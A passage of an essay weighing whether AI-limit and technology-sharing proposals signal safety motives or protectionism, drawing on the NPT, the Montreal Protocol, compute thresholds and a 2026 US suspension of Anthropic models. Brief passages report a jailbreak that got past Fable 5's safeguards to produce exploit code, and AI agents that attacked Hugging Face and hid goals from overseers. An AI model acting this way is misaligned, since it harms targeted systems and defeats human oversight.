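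Of the treaty's 178 members, 103 sponsored Canada's draft, and the UN conference record shows that eight more joined later. The opposition was divided. Nigeria preferred one short extension, Venezuela had its own version of a renewable term, and Egypt would support nothing until there was progress on bringing Israel into the treaty. Indonesia, Iran and others agreed on 25-year periods only in late April, after the conference had begun.

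Members never settled whether a vote would be open or secret. The choice mattered because the United States, Britain, France and Russia were pressing other governments hard, and a secret ballot would have made that pressure easier to defy. But Rauf, who served on the Canadian delegation, and Johnson think many states backed permanence because they already believed the treaty made them safer. That belief also limited their leverage, since few of them could credibly threaten to let the treaty expire.

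### What they got for giving it up

In its opening speech at the 1995 conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), South Africa suggested a compromise. The treaty would become permanent, but its members would also adopt a set of principles and review progress more strictly. The conference accepted the package without a vote on 11 May. *The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell, 2020) quotes a Canadian ambassador who summarised the aim as "permanence with accountability".

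| Promise in 1995 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Stricter reviews every five years, each with three preparatory sessions | The reviews continued, but several ended without an agreed final document |
| A complete ban on nuclear tests by September 1996 | The treaty opened for signature that month but has never entered into force |
| Talks on a treaty to stop making material for bombs | No treaty |
| "Systematic and progressive" efforts to reduce arsenals | Large American and Russian cuts, but no timetable for disarmament |
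| Support for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction | No such zone |

Iran's ambassador called the 1995 decision to make the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent a "conditional indefinite extension", according to the Acronym Institute. Rauf and Johnson describe the conference's decisions as linked but not conditional, which fits the later history better. Nothing in the package would end or suspend the treaty if the nuclear states broke their promises. The nuclear states had resisted any timetable for disarmament as unrealistic, and once the treaty was permanent, other members lost their best means of pressing for one. Some non-aligned governments felt so badly treated that they refused to agree to a final declaration.

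A disarmament campaigner who lobbied the delegates recalls in InDepthNews' *1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference in Retrospect* that he saw the decision on extending the treaty as a unique opportunity to press the nuclear states. He has a point, since if the members had chosen ten-year terms that lapsed without a positive vote, the nuclear states would have had to ask for renewal in 2005 and 2015. But governments that doubted the treaty would survive might have kept their own weapons options open, which would have made everyone less safe.

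The Non-Proliferation Treaty's 25-year term was poor evidence of the nuclear states' motives. The United States and the Soviet Union conceded it during negotiations and later worked to remove it. States protecting a monopoly would have done this, but states that sincerely feared the spread of nuclear weapons would also have wanted a permanent treaty. The term did create one occasion when the nuclear states needed other members' support, because the treaty had to be extended.

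An AI agreement could provide such occasions more often. Sceptical states could also insist that any promise they accepted in exchange for a longer term carried its own consequence if broken. For instance, if the United States promised to open its largest data centres to inspection by 2029, the agreement could release every other member from the cap on the day Washington missed the deadline.

### When the danger outlasts the date

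The obvious objection to sunset clauses is that a limit can expire while what it limits is still just as dangerous. This happened with New START, the 2010 treaty that capped American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons. The treaty allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021. It expired in February 2026, when both countries still had thousands of warheads.

An AI limit that expires could be worse than no limit, because labs would prepare for the end date. Suppose a cap held the largest training runs at one size for three years, while the supply of chips grew enough each year to support runs five times as large. When the cap lapsed, a lab could immediately start a run 125 times as large as its last. Its safety team would have had no models of intermediate size to learn from, and rival labs would be making the same jump.

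Expiry can depend on conditions instead of a date. A cap might end once labs show, in tests that outside experts can repeat, that they can control larger models. It might also end early if the incumbent stops admitting inspectors. Such terms meet the safety objection, but someone must judge whether the conditions hold. If a protectionist incumbent made that judgement itself, it could keep extending the cap by claiming each year that the conditions for ending it had not been met.

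The standard of proof for renewing or ending the cap is just as important. In July 2026, a UN scientific panel on AI warned that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). If renewal required proof that models above the cap had caused serious harm, the cap might lapse just before the harm occurred. It might never end if larger models first had to be proven safe, since nobody can test a model in every situation. A workable standard would probably lie in between, such as requiring the incumbent to show at each renewal that a specified danger was still credible, using evidence no more than a year or two old.

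Governments could also attach the expiry date to the incumbent's privileges and leave the limit itself in place. An agreement might let the incumbent keep an existing model above the cap for 18 months and keep its chip controls for two years, after which both exceptions would end unless the other members renewed them. If the members then failed to agree, the cap would still protect everyone, and the incumbent would lose its special treatment. A protectionist state would find this very unattractive, but a sincere government that feared a Chinese lead as much as runaway AI would too.

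### Why the threshold has to move

A threshold measured in FLOP stands in for a model's capability, which is harder to measure. As researchers find better training methods, the same amount of computation produces a more capable model. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take one twenty-seventh of that, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴, after three years. A government that wants to keep controlling the same capability has to lower the threshold accordingly.

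Estimates of this yearly gain vary widely, partly because researchers measure it on different tasks and partly because some methods help large runs much more than small ones. The table assumes that an H100 chip performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, as before, and that renting one costs $2 an hour.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | FLOP needed for the same capability after three years | H100 chips for a 100-day run | Rental cost |
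|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | $140 million |
| Twofold | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 | $17 million |
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,060 | $5 million |
| Tenfold | 10²³ | 29 | $140,000 |

Few organisations can spend $140 million on one training run, but many companies, universities and small governments can spend $5 million. Each reduction in the threshold would bring more of them under the rule. The leading labs would be little affected, because their new models would already be above the threshold. To poorer countries, it would look as if the incumbents had built their industry first and then kept extending the rule to everyone who followed.

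Yet a state motivated by safety would also want to lower the compute threshold over time. If a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 could help someone make a biological weapon, so could an equally capable model trained with far less compute in 2029. Lowering the threshold therefore does not by itself show a state's motive. Other states can learn more from how the incumbent treats its own models. If it lowers the threshold for newcomers, it should also have to withdraw or retest any of its existing models that have the same dangerous capability.

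There are also reasons to raise a threshold. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Very few models had passed that threshold when negotiators settled on it in late 2023, but dozens have since. A regulator interested only in the most advanced systems might want to raise it. Better defences could also justify a higher threshold. Once companies have fixed the flaws that a 2026 model could exploit, a model of the same ability is less dangerous to them.

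An incumbent that controlled the threshold could therefore find a respectable technical argument for moving it either way. The correct threshold after three years differs by a factor of 125 depending on whether the yearly gain is twofold or tenfold. A protectionist government could pick whichever estimate suited its companies, and outsiders would struggle to prove that the choice was dishonest.

Governments can avoid some of these problems by using capability thresholds, which apply when a model can do something dangerous, regardless of how much computation went into it. China's proposal for graded risk levels is broadly similar. But somebody has to decide which tests count and when a model has failed them, and this takes more judgement than counting operations.

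### What independence requires

Delegation takes that judgement away from the incumbent. In the earlier example, a protectionist leader would like a ban on new runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, which would leave the entrant permanently behind. An independent body might choose 10²⁷ and let the entrant catch up, or it might conclude that the leader's existing model was itself too dangerous to use. The leader would have to agree to be bound before knowing what the body would decide. A protectionist state and a safety-motivated state would both have to accept this uncertainty to send the signal, but only the safety-motivated state would gain something in return, because it wants the threshold set where the danger begins.

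All of this assumes that the incumbent can't control the body indirectly. A state that can block appointments can disable the body. From 2017, the United States refused to approve new judges for the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which was set up to hear appeals in trade disputes. Since December 2019 the Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear any. The United States argued that the judges had exceeded their powers, and it may have believed this, but other countries still lost the protection the Appellate Body had given them. An AI body would need fixed terms for its members and a rule that they stay in office until their successors take over.

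Funding can also weaken the panel's independence, though less visibly. If the leading state paid most of the budget in voluntary yearly contributions, the staff would know that an unwelcome ruling might lead it to cut their funding. Compulsory contributions set several years ahead would be safer, as would a small fee on large training runs. The experts would also need access to more than what labs publish, because otherwise they would have to set the threshold wherever those publications suggest.

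Voting rules determine whether the body can rule against an incumbent. If decisions had to be unanimous, one expert loyal to the incumbent could block any of them. A simple majority avoids this but might let a bloc of countries outvote everyone with technical experience.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, offers a compromise for votes among governments. If they can't reach consensus on deeper cuts, they can decide by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of developed ones, so neither group can impose a decision on the other.

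Finally, a ruling has to have some effect. Governments can easily ignore advice, but they would find it harder to ignore a threshold that became binding after 90 days unless a large majority of them rejected it. The incumbent would then have to find allies to stop the rule, instead of simply doing nothing.

### The UN's scientific panel

The best-known candidate for such a role is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the panel that August. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. They publish an annual report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and they may not deal with military AI.

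The appointment procedure is fairly independent. The Secretary-General recommended 40 names from more than 2,600 candidates, and the Assembly approved the list on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that only the United States and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The United States, the strongest incumbent, therefore could not block the appointments. Ukraine objected specifically to the expert nominated by Russia, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank.

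The panel's independence from companies is also in some doubt. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke notes that four members have their main jobs at large American technology firms. Oweke, who previously negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls that the bloc wanted governments to have some limited link to the panel. Richer countries fiercely opposed this, and the two sides evidently feared different kinds of influence.

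The panel is weaker on the other requirements. It must rely on secretariat support from the UN's existing resources and on voluntary donations, which donors must disclose. Its task is to assess existing research, so it has no right to see labs' private information. The resolution does not specify how members should settle disagreements. Britain asked the new members to agree on their own procedures and publish them. The General Assembly may reconsider the panel's mandate in its session beginning in September 2027.

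Still, the panel has been willing to criticise. Its first thematic brief, in September 2026, covered the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports the experts' concern that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. A panel that can embarrass the leading American lab has some independence, but it can't force that lab to change.

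### Who can set a binding line?

The International AI Safety Report has even less formal power. Governments commissioned it after the first AI safety summit, held in Britain in 2023. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel, leads the writing, and Britain provides the secretariat. Around 30 countries and several international organisations name representatives to advise him. The report summarises research on what AI can do and how it might cause harm, and it deliberately recommends no policies.

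The EU's scientific panel is closer to a regulator. The European Commission chooses its members, up to 60 experts who must be independent of AI companies. They can send the Commission a formal alert that a particular model poses a systemic risk, even if its training used less than the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission then decides whether to place the model under the stricter rules. It can also change the threshold, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months.

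A company whose model is above this threshold has to test it for systemic risks, reduce them, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a company that fails to do so up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more, and can order it to withdraw a model from the European market. But the threshold doesn't cap training, and it doesn't apply to models that companies never offer in Europe. Not everyone considers the Commission neutral, either. American officials have complained for years that European digital rules single out American companies, so in this case the incumbent is the one that suspects protectionism.

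The Montreal Protocol comes closest to what sceptical states might want from an AI agreement. Its expert panels assess the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years, and the parties use these assessments to decide whether to tighten the limits. In 1987 the parties agreed to halve their use of the main chemicals by the end of the century. In 1990 they changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline to 1996 for developed countries. Such changes bind every party after six months, even those that voted against them, but adding a new chemical requires an amendment that each government must ratify. The parties also created a fund to help poorer countries comply.

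| Body | Who chooses the experts | What the experts can do | Who can set a binding line |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | The Secretary-General proposes, the General Assembly appoints | Publish reports and briefs that prescribe nothing | Nobody |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair, with advisers named by governments | Summarise research | Nobody |
| EU scientific panel | European Commission | Advise, and send alerts about particular models | European Commission, for the EU market |
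| Montreal Protocol panels | The treaty's parties | Assess the evidence and the options | The parties, by a two-thirds vote if necessary |

None of these groups of experts can set a binding limit. In Brussels and under the Montreal Protocol, politicians and officials decide, and the experts make it harder for them to choose a number that the evidence doesn't support. An AI agreement on the Montreal model would still take a good deal of discretion from the United States, because other governments could tighten the limit against its wishes. The comparison is imperfect, though, because governments could measure the production of ozone-damaging chemicals in tonnes, and manufacturers soon had substitutes to sell.

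### Washington's refusal

Some governments want a new institution with more authority. On 21 September 2026, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) called on UN members to explore creating one that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The 22 leaders who signed it include those of Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* points out that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, and that the call specified no thresholds. Even if such an institution existed, a duty to convene would only oblige governments to meet.

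A text from November has fewer signatories, but some of them are companies. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) states that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, six governments and ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, endorsed it. The companies promised to allow some independent testing and to shut systems down when things go wrong. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has signed, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

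The United States has rejected delegation entirely. At the February vote, its representative called the UN panel "a significant overreach" of the organisation's mandate. The Philippine newspaper Inquirer quotes an American delegate as saying that her country would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to influence by authoritarian regimes. In September, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme to control superintelligence. According to Anews' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026), he called the country the leader in the field and saw no reason to pause or to accept new global governance structures.

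A protectionist government would have refused in the same terms, but so might a sincere one that expected China and Russia to gain influence over the institution, which is the reason the American delegate gave. The refusal should therefore make a sceptical state only somewhat more doubtful of American sincerity. The objection to the UN panel is harder to explain this way. The panel can only summarise published research, so states would cede no authority to it, and a safety-motivated state would have given up almost nothing by accepting it.

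American law is another obstacle. In 2006, a federal appeals court held that a decision by the Montreal Protocol's parties on exemptions for a pesticide was not enforceable law in American courts. If a president promised to obey an international AI body, the courts might not hold the government to that promise.

Kratsios encouraged each country to legislate for itself, and Congress could limit its own discretion without creating a global institution. It could pass a law that set a compute threshold for American labs, expired after two years, and required evidence from an outside scientific panel before renewal. The law could also require the responsible agency to adopt the panel's recommended threshold or publish its reasons for refusing. Congress could repeal the law at any time, so it would bind Congress only weakly. But a foreign government could compare the panel's threshold with the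 agency's and see which was stricter.

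## Do technology transfer and benefit-sharing show good faith?

Even if the United States refused to join any international body, it could pay for computing centres abroad, open its best models to foreign users, or share some of its AI technology. A country with no frontier AI developer would probably value these offers more than a cap on American training runs, which would give it nothing it could use.

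Sharing also looks like a useful but imperfect test of motive. It gives away some of a state's advantage, which a protectionist state wants to keep. A safety-motivated state minds that loss less, and may even welcome it if countries that gain from AI become more willing to accept limits. But because it fears dangerous AI, it also has reason to withhold the technology that is dangerous.

### Why a sincere state might refuse to share

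Suppose a leading AI state is deciding whether to publish the weights of its best model, which would shrink its lead. A protectionist state values that loss at 8 and a safety-motivated state at 3. If either would gain 5 from being believed to care about safety, only the safety-motivated state publishes, and other states learn its motive.

If the model could also help someone attack a power grid, the safety-motivated state would count that harm as 7, raising its total cost to 10. The protectionist state ignores the danger, so its cost stays at 8. Neither state publishes if being believed is worth 5. If it is worth 9, only the protectionist state publishes, and a sceptical state that took publication as proof of sincerity would trust the wrong government.

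Equal caps and inspections make AI safer, but sharing the most capable technology can make it less safe. An American refusal to hand over weights or top chips could therefore come from caution or protectionism, and neither Beijing nor Washington can fairly cite it as proof of one or the other.

Much of what an incumbent could share is far less dangerous than model weights. It could offer finished applications, such as a program that reads X-rays, or hosted access, which lets users send requests to a model on the developer's servers without getting a copy.

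| What the incumbent could share | Would a protectionist state withhold it? | Would a safety-motivated state withhold it? | Can the incumbent take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Only large sums | No | It can stop future payments |
| Finished applications | No, it would gladly sell them | Rarely | Yes, if they run on its servers |
| Hosted access to models | From foreign competitors, or for its best models | Only if it can't screen users | Yes, at once |
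| Computing power in its own data centres | If there is enough to train a rival model | Only if it can't monitor the use | Yes, at once |
| Safety tools | Those that also make models more useful | Rarely | No |
| Chips | Yes | Yes, unless inspectors can check their use | No, but it can stop repairs and replacements |
| Weights of its best models | Yes | Yes, if the models are dangerous | No |
| Training know-how | Yes | Yes, if it helps to build dangerous models | No |

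Safety tools can be hard to classify because some also have commercial or offensive uses. Researchers developed training from human feedback partly to make models follow people's intentions, but companies also used it to turn language models into chatbots they could sell. A tool that finds flaws in software helps both defenders and attackers. A safety-motivated state would share most tests and safeguards freely, but might withhold a test that would show people how to misuse a model.

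The most informative offers are those that only a protectionist state would mind making. They include large sums that the recipient can spend with any supplier, enough monitored computing power to matter, and access to the best models on the same day and on the same terms as American customers.

The best test of motive is whether a government shares technology with a friendly country that has capable developers, such as France or South Korea. Such a country could take business from American labs without threatening American security. Sharing with Laos would be weaker evidence of sincerity, because even a protectionist government could be generous to a country that is unlikely to build a competing model soon. Sharing with China would be a much greater sacrifice, but refusing to do so wouldn't show protectionism, because a sincere government that feared Chinese power would also refuse.

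A cap on training compute could reduce the conflict between sharing and safety. If governments set the cap where they think the danger begins, a safety-motivated state has much less reason to stop other countries from building models well below it. Under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, the United States could lend a foreign developer 14,500 H100 chips in a monitored American data centre. The developer could then train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, a tenth of the limit, in about 200 days. A government that refused even this would need a reason other than the danger of very large models.

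Technology shared under a cap on training compute might still have military value. A smaller model can be useful to an army, and a developer that learns to train efficiently at 10²⁶ FLOP can use most of the same methods at 10²⁸ if the agreement collapses. Lending computing power and keeping the methods secret would be safer, but it would also leave the recipient behind.

### Proposals and their conditions

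In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), Dennis, Manning and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute, define benefit-sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider benefits. In a summary of the work, Clare, Manning and Dennis distinguish between sharing resources, access and profits. Advocates of benefit-sharing usually want economic development, more technological independence for poorer countries, or some geopolitical gain.

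Cheap access to an American model may help a poor country's farmers and teachers, but it may also make it less likely that anyone there will build an alternative. A leading AI state seeking geopolitical gain might prefer that no alternative be built.

A state can share profits from AI without spreading the technology. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) mentions the Windfall Clause, a proposal that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits. A state could make a similar promise. It would cost nothing now, and would cost the most if the state's AI later made it enormously rich, so a state that hoped to dominate the world economy should be reluctant to sign. But if a state signed and then did become dominant, it might be impossible to make it pay.

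Other proposals use sharing to persuade countries to accept limits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that access to AI resources could attract states far from the frontier to a treaty. It cites the view of Dennis and colleagues that leading states might like the idea because it could increase their global market share. It also describes a certification scheme in which member states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states.

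*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the United States and its democratic allies make three commitments: to regulate their own frontier AI; to share the benefits of safe systems widely, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out; and to stop non-members from undercutting the first two, partly through export controls. The first addresses the complaint that the leading state restrains only others. A Chinese reader would probably notice the third, because it would keep the chip controls in place while the allies decided who could join.

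*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a jointly run Frontier AI Collaborative, which would acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them to people the market underserves. More speculatively, it could give countries a legitimate way to use powerful AI and so reduce competition between them. The Collaborative would be a stronger signal of good faith than aid from Washington if its members chose the recipients together. It would also need very good security, because thieves could steal the technology from it as well as from a lab.

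Sharing is weaker evidence of good faith when it comes with conditions. An incumbent that shares only with countries that accept its limits is buying their consent. Suppose $1 billion a year from the United States persuades ten countries to stay under a cap, and their compliance protects American sales worth $50 billion. A protectionist government would make the same payment. The ten countries may still be right to take the money, because it compensates them whatever Washington's motive, but they shouldn't treat it as much evidence of sincerity.

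### What countries had received by late 2026

The United Nations has tried to raise money that no single incumbent would control. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, its members asked for options for financing AI capacity in developing countries. Secretary-General António Guterres then proposed a Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he set a target of $3 billion in voluntary contributions.

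That sum could train many people, but it is too small to compete in frontier AI development. Spent entirely on renting H100 chips at $2 an hour, it would cover about two training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP. The French developer Mistral was reportedly seeking a larger sum, $3.5 billion, from investors in June, according to *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). Even a protectionist incumbent could easily afford to pay for the whole fund.

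China's offers have so far centred on training and membership. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 President Xi Jinping announced 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars for developing countries and promised cooperation with regional bodies such as the African Union. That is about 37 places for each of the 134 countries in the developing world's main UN bloc. The courses may be useful, but they reveal little about China's motives, because they cost it almost nothing and introduce foreign officials to Chinese products.

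The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched the same week with 28 other countries, may eventually offer more. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes its principles as extensive consultation and "joint contribution for shared benefit". Its founders chose Shanghai for the headquarters. Guterres, who attended the signing, told the conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Members could test the organisation by asking for computing power that they control, or for a vote on China's proposed export licences for frontier models.

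Chinese labs have probably given poorer countries more usable technology by publishing their models' weights than either government has through its official programmes. But publishing weights also won the labs users, and a safety-motivated state might want to restrict it. When Alibaba held back the weights of its latest flagship model in November, a country that relied on Chinese models was worse off, whether or not the reason was safety.

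American sharing is mostly commercial. In July 2025, President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies offer foreign buyers a package of chips, data systems, models and applications. The programme gives selected packages diplomatic and financial support, according to *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026). The order's stated aim was to extend American leadership in AI and make other countries less dependent on technology from America's adversaries.

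Rich buyers have fared best. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised state-backed companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips. According to Chavez, Washington has also promised the Emirates continued supplies as long as they follow its security terms, and officials called the promise "ironclad" in spring 2026. Most African governments could not afford such a deal.

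American advisers have openly described the strategic benefits of sharing. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended using chips as leverage to strike deals with countries that might side with either power. CNAS (2025), a think tank in Washington, wanted the government to promote useful applications abroad partly to "reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute", meaning computing power that other countries could use to train their own frontier models. It supported data centres in the Gulf, with safeguards to stop the Gulf states from overtaking America in computing power.

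A safety-motivated state may want fewer countries training frontier models because each one adds to the danger, while a protectionist state wants fewer competitors. Either would follow this advice and offer applications instead of the means to build them. Outsiders can learn more from whether recipients are free to switch suppliers. If a hospital in Nairobi can move its data to another supplier and keep its system running, the incumbent has given up some control. A grant that pays only for American software on American servers mostly secures a customer for the incumbent.

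### The suspension of Mythos and Fable

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations, which used it to find and fix security flaws. Three days later, the Commerce Department order described earlier barred foreign nationals from both.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order cited national security but did not give specific details of the concern. An American official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the order (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

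Officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had found prompts that made the model identify software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic said that weaker models, including a Chinese one, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but it also trained a new filter, which it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases.

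The government restored access in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos to "certain trusted partners", which Anthropic described as a set of American organisations. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was still unclear what Anthropic had changed to address the specific concern about foreign nationals.

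The order has a credible safety explanation. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published an analysis arguing that it was probably a disputed safety intervention that used the wrong legal instrument. Export controls were immediately available, and they apply to foreigners by design.

Still, a sceptical government had grounds to suspect protectionism. The order's terms would have let an American criminal keep using Fable while barring a British hospital. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell American users from foreign ones, and American organisations were the first to get Mythos back. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) quotes a Commerce spokesman saying the department had worked "to ensure America remains the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security", which an official could have said out of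 either protectionism or concern for safety.

Most foreign reactions were more about dependence than motive. Nolan quotes politicians in Britain, France, Finland and Germany. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada and Singapore. The French AI and Digital Council said that the long-feared "kill switch" had become real.

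The European Commission was more measured. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", The Decoder reports, but he called the problem a shared challenge. In China Daily, *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared the order to Cold War tactics.

India had more reason to complain than most. *Anthropic blackout*, a column in The Indian Express, says the country had reportedly secured access to Mythos-class models only two weeks earlier, after sustained lobbying and solely to defend critical infrastructure. The EU's cybersecurity agency had a similar arrangement. The column concludes that Washington could end even carefully negotiated access overnight, but advises against trying to build everything at home. Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* reports that the Indian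 government started work on a strategy for domestically controlled AI infrastructure.

Allies still wanted American models after the suspension. Within days, leaders at the G7 summit in France were discussing a scheme to give "trusted partners" access. President Emmanuel Macron argued there that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it might be shut off at any moment (Stargardter 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). Chavez takes this as a sign that allies want guaranteed access more than independence, at least for now.

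A developer that discovers a dangerous flaw should be able to withdraw its model, and a safety-motivated state would insist on keeping that power. But the same power makes hosted access weak evidence of good faith, because the leading state can gain trust now and cut the recipient off later. Publishing the weights would end the recipient's dependence on the developer but would also make it impossible to recall a dangerous model.

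Chavez proposes that Washington limit cutoffs to reasons listed in advance, such as diversion of the technology to banned users, theft of model weights and serious security breaches. Washington would normally give notice and a chance to fix the problem, choose the narrowest restriction that worked, and keep essential services such as health care running. He would try these terms in the American AI Exports Program first and move them into law later, since a new president can quickly cancel an executive promise.

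His best precedent is satellite navigation. The United States used to degrade the GPS signal that civilians received. It stopped in 2000, and in 2007 it committed to building future satellites without the ability to degrade the signal. Removing that ability is more convincing than promising not to use it. Nobody would want to give up the ability to cut off access to a model that might prove dangerous, but the same idea could work for older models. An incumbent could place the weights of a well-tested model with a neutral custodian, who would release them to recipients if Washington cut off access for a reason outside the agreed list.

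### Paying China and India to give up CFCs

The Multilateral Fund of the Montreal Protocol is the strongest historical argument for sharing. When governments signed the protocol in 1987, China and India stayed out. Industrial countries had produced most of the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that were damaging the ozone layer, and wanted poorer countries to use more expensive substitutes, many of which Western companies would sell. China and India had more than a third of the world's people but few refrigerators, so growth in their CFC use could have undone much of what the protocol achieved.

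China and India both demanded money and technology. The United States opposed a new fund until shortly before a June 1990 conference in London, partly because it didn't want to set a precedent for climate change. The parties then agreed on $160 million for the first three years, rising to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund wasn't the only reason to join, because the protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it.

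The sums were too small to prove much about American motives. The United States contributed about a quarter of the $240 million over three years, or $20 million a year, which a government that only wanted to sell substitutes could have paid willingly. The fund worked because it addressed a specific complaint. It covered the extra cost of changing to new chemicals and equipment, and developing countries held half of the 14 seats on the committee that approved the spending.

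Recipients also gained some protection against broken promises. A developing country that had not received enough money or technology to meet its obligations could notify the other parties, who then had to consider the case. Until they did, nobody could start non-compliance proceedings against it. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion for projects.

Technology proved harder to get than money. The parties promised to transfer substitutes on "fair and most favourable conditions", but private companies owned the patents. One supplier reportedly quoted $25 million to an Indian company that wanted to make a common substitute. Instead of the fee, the supplier would accept a majority stake in a joint venture or limits on the Indian company's exports.

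Under the Montreal Protocol, sharing technology also improved safety, because every factory that received the new technology released less of the dangerous chemical. AI capability has no such safer substitute, but a similar fund could pay the extra cost of being careful, including security against model theft, independent tests, and the business a developer loses by staying under a cap. A safety-motivated incumbent would want that work done anyway. Contributing to a fund large enough to compensate a serious competitor would reveal more about the contributor's motives than the Montreal payments did.

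### The seabed duty that industrial countries rejected

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea went further and made technology transfer compulsory. It declared minerals on the deep ocean floor the common heritage of mankind. To mine them, companies would need a contract from an International Seabed Authority, which would also have its own mining arm, the Enterprise. If the Enterprise could not buy suitable equipment or know-how on the open market, contractors had to make theirs available on fair commercial terms. Developing countries mining a reserved site could obtain technology in the same way.

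On paper, this was a strong commitment. It would have helped future competitors, it covered exactly what a protectionist state would guard, and companies had to accept it in order to mine. President Reagan refused to sign the convention in 1982, objecting, among other things, to the compulsory transfer of private technology. Other industrial countries also did not accept the seabed rules, and nearly all the countries that brought the convention into force were developing countries.

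They had written generous terms for an industry that did not yet exist and that few of them could start alone. In July 1994, four months before the convention took effect, governments adopted an agreement that set the transfer duty aside. The Enterprise and developing countries would have to look for technology on the open market or through joint ventures. If they failed, the Authority could ask contractors and their governments to help on terms that protected intellectual property. Germany, Japan and Britain joined over the next three years. The United States signed the new agreement, but the Senate has never approved it.

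The refusals were weak evidence of motive. A government protecting its mining companies would have rejected the duty to transfer technology, and so would one that wanted the oceans managed fairly but disliked forcing firms to share their technology. A demand that American labs hand over their training methods would probably meet the same response. Complying would also be riskier, because training methods could do more harm in the wrong hands than mining equipment.

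Developing countries might have kept more if the original duty to transfer technology had been narrower. For AI, they could ask for a fixed amount of computing power, or for licences to named models after a set delay. Both are easier to price than a general duty, and governments could buy them from companies instead of forcing companies to give them away.

### Atoms for Peace

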